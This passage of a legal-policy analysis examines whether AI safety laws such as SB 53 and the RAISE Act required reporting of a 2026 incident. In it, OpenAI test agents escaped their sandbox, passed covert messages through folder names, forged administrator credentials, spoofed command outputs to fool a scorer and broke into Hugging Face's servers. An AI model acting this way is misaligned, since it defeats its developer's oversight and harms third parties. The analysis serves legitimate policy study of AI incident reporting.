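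SB 53 says explicitly that the general whistleblower law still applies, which is the best reply to the critics. Under that law, the thousands of employees outside safety teams can report that a company broke its safety framework or made a misleading statement about an abandoned model. But it doesn't protect them if they report a danger that breaks no law, and neither law covers contractors.

The gap for contractors matters especially before release, because developers often hire outsiders to test unreleased models. A contractor who works full-time for one developer might persuade a court that they are really an employee, and Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* notes that California defines "employee" expansively. A testing firm that loses its contract after reporting a dangerous model would find that much harder to argue.

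### What New York leaves in place

The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out. However, the Act preserves rights under other laws, and New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. According to LawAI, the New York law extends to contractors and covers violations of law as well as dangers to public health or safety, even if only one person is in danger.

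Suppose a shelved model could help someone fatally poison 20 people, and its developer has broken no law. A contractor in Manhattan who reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific may be protected for reporting it. A safety researcher in San Francisco would not be protected under SB 53, because 20 deaths are too few to count as a catastrophic risk. But the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel, so the contractor might have to give their name to report the danger internally.

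## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the proposals to amend SB 53

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. Most of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI never released. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law.

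### How the agents got out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent must use a given weakness in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but let them download software packages through an internal server.

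Some of the 898 tasks may have had no solution, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and the package server was one of the few things they could reach.

Agents had been misusing that server in training since the spring. In May they began leaving one another notes on it, and by 26 May some were using it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both around then. On 26 June, agents gave themselves administrator access to the server. An alert the next day led staff to the message board, but they decided the test could continue. The server failed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. Staff then discovered the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July.

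The agents were online again by 8 July and soon built a new message board out of folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of its servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for its internal systems.

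METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They had already found a shortcut to the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, which set off an alert. The next day, OpenAI connected its tests to the Hugging Face attack, and it announced the connection on 21 July.

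### Whether OpenAI meant to release the model

OpenAI's first announcement, as KQED quoted it, called the main model "pre-release", which suggested that a release would follow. OpenAI's August report describes the model as a research prototype "not intended for release" that only a small number of staff used. METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran this prototype. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers.

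METR attributes the claim about release to OpenAI and did not verify it. It also did not investigate whether the prototype might have contributed to products indirectly, for example by producing training data for other models.

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models and locked away their weights. Two days later it stopped training and running the prototype and the models derived from it. The prototype is therefore abandoned but still in storage.

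The incident-reporting duty covers only frontier models, so whether it applies to the prototype depends on the prototype's size, regardless of OpenAI's plans for it. OpenAI doesn't say how many operations it used to train the prototype, but describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the state concluded

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told an Assembly hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. An OES spokesperson told the outlet that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

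Neither remark identifies the condition that OES thought was missing. The spokesperson's point is true, but it applies better to a company hacked by criminals than to one whose own models do the hacking. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed accounts of forged credentials and altered records. OES may have known these details privately, but the spokesperson's general statement doesn't show whether the office considered them.

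A court would not have to accept OES's view, and neither would Attorney General Rob Bonta, who announced an investigation of the attack. His November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older state laws, which don't require him to prove that the event was a critical safety incident, so the lawsuit doesn't necessarily mean he agrees with OES.

### The categories that require harm

OES was right about three of the four kinds of incident. OpenAI lost control of the agents in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but no account of the attack mentions an injury or the theft of OpenAI's weights. OpenAI describes the theft of credentials and data but does not describe losses near $1 billion.

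The event was therefore reportable only if it fell into the deception category.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

The message board is weak evidence of deception, although one agent called it a "covert mailbox". METR's account suggests that the agents put messages in folder names because their limited permissions allowed it. The messages were abbreviated but mostly in English, so an employee who opened the right folder could have seen that agents were communicating. The agents subverted a control by defeating OpenAI's attempt to isolate them, but they did so without misleading anyone.

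The altered records are better evidence. Agents developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, which could have let them fake an honest solution to their task. METR found false results in about 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials. In one, an agent appeared to run a command to print "REAL" and received "SPOOFTEST" instead.

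OpenAI reports little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers, and METR likewise found that they were trying to trick the automated scorer. This is no defense if deceiving a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer, which seems the better reading. OpenAI could argue more persuasively that the agents had no monitoring to subvert, because the check they feared didn't exist. A regulator would answer that the definition covers attempts, and that false entries could mislead employees who later read the transcripts.

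OpenAI adds that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means that its logs accurately recorded the false results that the agents received.

The forged credentials may be the strongest evidence. On 26 June, agents presented the package server with a forged administrator's pass, and the server gave them a valid one. On 13 July, agents stole the server's key for signing such passes. Six days later, agents running another unreleased model found material left over from the earlier attack and used it to make a new pass. According to OpenAI, they also gained access to a cloud cluster and made themselves its administrators.

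An agent that presents a forged credential to a server is arguably using a deceptive technique, just as a person who shows a guard a forged pass deceives the guard. OpenAI could object that most hacking involves feeding a computer something false, so this reading would stretch a category about deception to cover hacking in general. But a court could distinguish forging an identity from exploiting a flaw. For example, the agents misused the package server when they got it to fetch web pages for them, but they did not pretend to be anyone else.

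SB 53's deception category covers only models that deceive their own developer. If the forged passes count as deception, the most important events for SB 53 are therefore the attacks on OpenAI's own systems, not the one on Hugging Face. METR describes an agent that submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, which was plainly deceptive but was aimed at Hugging Face rather than OpenAI.

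### Whether the hacking test was exempt

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably doesn't cover ExploitGym, despite KQED's claim that the law excludes such tests. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit a weakness in a target program. According to METR, the instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that using another method would mean failure. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended, so it is hard to argue that it designed the test to produce them.

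OpenAI's best argument would be that hackers often forge credentials, so a company that removes a model's safeguards and gives it a hacking test should expect forgery. But the agents' task in ExploitGym was to attack a target program, not the server that OpenAI used to confine them. The exclusion is even less relevant to the events of May, because agents were misusing the server during training that month.

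OES may have relied on the exclusion without mentioning it. If so, it probably read the exclusion too broadly.

### Whether the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe

OpenAI's best defense concerns the condition about catastrophic risk. The deception must occur "in a manner" that demonstrates a material increase in that risk, so an alarming attack overall isn't enough. The altered records were small trials by agents trying to pass a test, and it is hard to see how they made a billion-dollar disaster more likely.

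OpenAI could also point out that the conditions were unusual, since it had switched off safeguards and given some agents far more time to reason than customers can buy. When it later repeated the test with the setup it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

A regulator would answer that ChatGPT's setup protects customers, while SB 53 also covers risks from development, where OpenAI wasn't using that setup. The agents had evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, and the statute lists both as ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so agents with access to its systems and a more destructive goal could have tried to spread malicious code to those companies. Very large losses were therefore arguably foreseeable.

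OpenAI's statements help the regulator. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the event a "warning shot" and acknowledges that OpenAI's models are reaching a level that could allow a real loss of control. This suggests OpenAI learned that the risk was higher than it had assumed. OpenAI could reply that it was warning about what future models might do, not admitting that a catastrophe was foreseeable in July.

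OES's conclusion is reasonable if the altered records are the only deception, but if the forged passes also count, OpenAI was probably required to file a report. The agents used the passes to take over systems that were supposed to confine them, which is strong evidence about whether OpenAI could contain a more dangerous model. Counting the passes as deception seems the slightly better reading because SB 53 calls for a liberal construction, but a court could reasonably disagree.

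If a report was due and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the deadline was 4 August. OpenAI's public announcement would not have replaced a report to OES. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities, but that doesn't establish that it filed a report with OES.

OpenAI may also have to send OES a confidential summary, even if the event wasn't reportable. If testing counts as internal use, and OpenAI's investigation assessed whether testing such models could cause a catastrophe, its next internal-use summary must cover that assessment.

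### The same events under New York's laws

If the same events happened in 2027, with the present RAISE Act in effect, the arguments would be nearly the same as in California. The Act has no instruction to interpret it liberally, which would help OpenAI. But OES's view would not bind the DFS office, which can also make its own rules. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably fall under the Act because it has users in New York, while the prototype would need some other connection to the state.

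The 2025 text of the RAISE Act, printed by the New York State Senate, would have made the case for reporting the intrusion much stronger. The event fit two of that text's kinds of safety incident, neither of which required deception. It involved autonomous behavior, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the failure of a control, because OpenAI's network restrictions had not worked.

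The event would still have had to be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which could come from a model committing certain crimes without meaningful human intervention. An unsupervised break-in at another company is fairly direct evidence that a model can do this. OpenAI could have disputed the scale and argued that the 2025 text covered only deployed models, but the second argument would not have worked for GPT-5.6 Sol.

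The 2025 text of the RAISE Act set a 72-hour reporting deadline, as the present Act does. The table shows that deadline and California's 15-day deadline, counted from four moments when OpenAI's staff learned something important. The deadlines would apply only if what they learned was reportable.

| What staff learned | Date | 72 hours later | 15 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet | About 26 May | About 29 May | About 10 June |
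| Agents were using the package server to reach other parts of the network | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents had gained administrator control of the server | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

With a 72-hour deadline, any of the first three discoveries could have led to a report before the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. The 5 July discovery is the most likely to have qualified under the 2025 text, because by then staff had clear evidence that an important control had failed.

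### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Senator Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident because several "pathways" could trigger the bill.

He is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to tell the attorney general about an AI safety incident within 72 hours. New York's 2025 text borrowed much of SB 1047's definition of such an incident, including the two kinds that fit the attack. SB 1047's thresholds for critical harm included mass casualties and $500 million in damage, half of what SB 53 requires, from certain crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight.

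It is not certain that SB 1047 would have covered the prototype, because the bill applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and OpenAI has not published the prototype's training compute or cost. OpenAI could also have disputed the increase in risk, as it could under the 2025 New York text.

SB 1047 had other requirements that didn't depend on an incident. Developers would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely before training began, and a yearly outside audit from 2026. These duties would have applied even to a model the developer never planned to release. The bill's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have been less helpful, because it made an exception for training and reasonable evaluation.

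It is harder to know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the bill's audits and safety obligations could have helped prevent such losses of control. An auditor might have noticed that agents could misuse the package server. But the shutdown switch the bill required would have worked only if someone used it, and in June OpenAI's staff decided to let the test continue.

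### What OpenAI asked for

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI defines these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

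This would cover a model before its developer abandoned it, and the word "could" would include attacks that failed. The attack on Hugging Face clearly fits. But OpenAI's wording leaves out several similar events:

- an agent takes over its developer's own servers;
- an agent deletes another company's data without reading or exposing it;
- an agent attacks another company while employees are using it for ordinary work, outside training and evaluation.

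OpenAI separately asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal security controls. That would address the attacks on OpenAI's own servers. However, the request that Engadget quotes covers monitoring and protection but wouldn't require companies to tell the state what the monitoring finds. A company could detect an attack, abandon the model and keep the matter private, unless the amendment also changed the definition of a reportable incident.

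The request closely resembles what OpenAI had already decided to do. The company now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. A legal duty to do the same would change little for OpenAI and would bind its competitors, though that isn't a reason to reject a useful rule. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

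### Proposals from legislators and advocates

Lawmakers have proposed broader changes, some of which are not amendments to SB 53. On 3 September, Wiener joined New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, an author of the original RAISE Act, and other lawmakers in calling for leading developers to slow down. Slowing down might reduce the number of dangerous prototypes, but it would not inform the state about the ones companies abandon.

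Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he wants a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning. Such regulation could cover an abandoned model, because developers use reinforcement learning before release. It would also focus on the stage at which OpenAI's agents first learned to misuse the package server.

In November, the governor's expert panel proposed independent testing, which would let an outside tester examine a model before its developer abandoned it. The state might not learn the results, depending on who received them. Responding to criticism of the SB 1047 veto, Newsom's office told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to change as threats evolved.

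Before the attack, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had published a paper arguing that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard. The group recommended letting an agency adjust which models and incidents a federal law covers. The agency could then include abandoned models and near misses without waiting for new legislation. It could also remove requirements, so the result would depend on who ran the agency.

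In the Carnegie report of 10 November, Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents such as unauthorized access to outside databases to become more frequent and consequential. Their call for better information on serious incidents would support reports about abandoned models, because a model can break into a database before its developer decides whether to release it. They also say that California must decide early how to sort incident information. Their views may influence the state because one member of the writing group, Michael Chen, has since joined OES.

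A narrower amendment could remove the injury requirement from the loss-of-control category. OpenAI would then have had to report the Hugging Face attack whether or not its agents had deceived the company. The July 2025 version of SB 53 partly did this by including loss of control that damaged property, though OpenAI might have disputed whether stolen data and compromised servers counted as property damage.

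Congress could block any of these state amendments by passing the FRONTIER Act as introduced, though the revised version would probably allow them.

### The value of early reports

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out. The signs didn't reach the right people. OpenAI admits that a team saw agents using a message board in late May, and that the leaders responding to the security incident on 5 July didn't understand its significance.

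A reporting duty might have helped even if the state had done nothing with the report. Someone at OpenAI would have had to describe the problem, decide how serious it was and probably involve a lawyer, which would have made it harder to keep the information within one team. The state could also have asked why testing was about to resume. But SB 53 would not have let the state order OpenAI to stop, and a report sent on 8 July would have left it only three days before the attack on Hugging Face.

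Reports from several companies could also reveal patterns that no single company can see. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. If OES had known in June about that incident, it might have taken the next warning more seriously.

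### Noise, secrecy and the effect on testing

The main difficulty with reporting near misses is their number. OpenAI writes that every current frontier language model sometimes cheats on tasks to earn a higher score. If developers had to report every attempt, OES might receive thousands of reports about models that looked up answers or altered a test, and could easily overlook the few that mattered.

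Even one serious incident can be hard to analyze. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. They still had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that those agents made mistakes. A state office could not investigate every report it received this way.

A legislature could reduce the number of minor reports by requiring immediate reports only when a model crosses an important boundary, such as reaching the internet without permission or gaining administrator access. Companies could summarize lesser events every quarter. OpenAI now makes a similar distinction internally. Its most serious alerts summon staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But a law that relied on each company's own alerts would give companies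 a reason to set high thresholds for them, so the statute or regulations would need to define the boundaries.

Early reports can also contain dangerous information. On 6 July, OpenAI told the maker of its package server about a flaw that the agents had exploited. A public report of the flaw before the maker fixed it would have helped criminals. Both states avoid this problem by keeping incident reports confidential.

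But a confidential report doesn't warn the potential victims. Hugging Face discovered the attack without OpenAI's help and announced it four days before OpenAI made the connection. A duty to notify affected companies might therefore do more good than a report to the state. In May, for example, agents used exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have cancelled those credentials and watched for further activity if OpenAI had understood this and told it.

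Secrecy also limits what the public can learn from a voluntary investigation. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and it excluded its own response and the adequacy of its safeguards from the investigation. Calvin told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, is still an open question. A reporting mandate could require companies to answer such questions, though only state officials might see the answers.

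A stricter law could discourage tests like ExploitGym, which OpenAI was running to decide what safeguards its models needed. If every failure in a test led to an investigation, a company might choose easier tests or run fewer of them. It might also be less willing to invite outside investigators. METR acknowledges considering this risk when it negotiated the wording of its report with OpenAI, but it stands by its conclusions.

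This concern is a good reason not to punish companies merely for reporting a failed test, but a weaker reason to exempt attacks on other organizations, which are harmed whether or not the test was useful. A duty to monitor models, like the one OpenAI proposes, would also make it harder for a company to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. It would work best if the company also had to report what it found, even if it had already abandoned the model.
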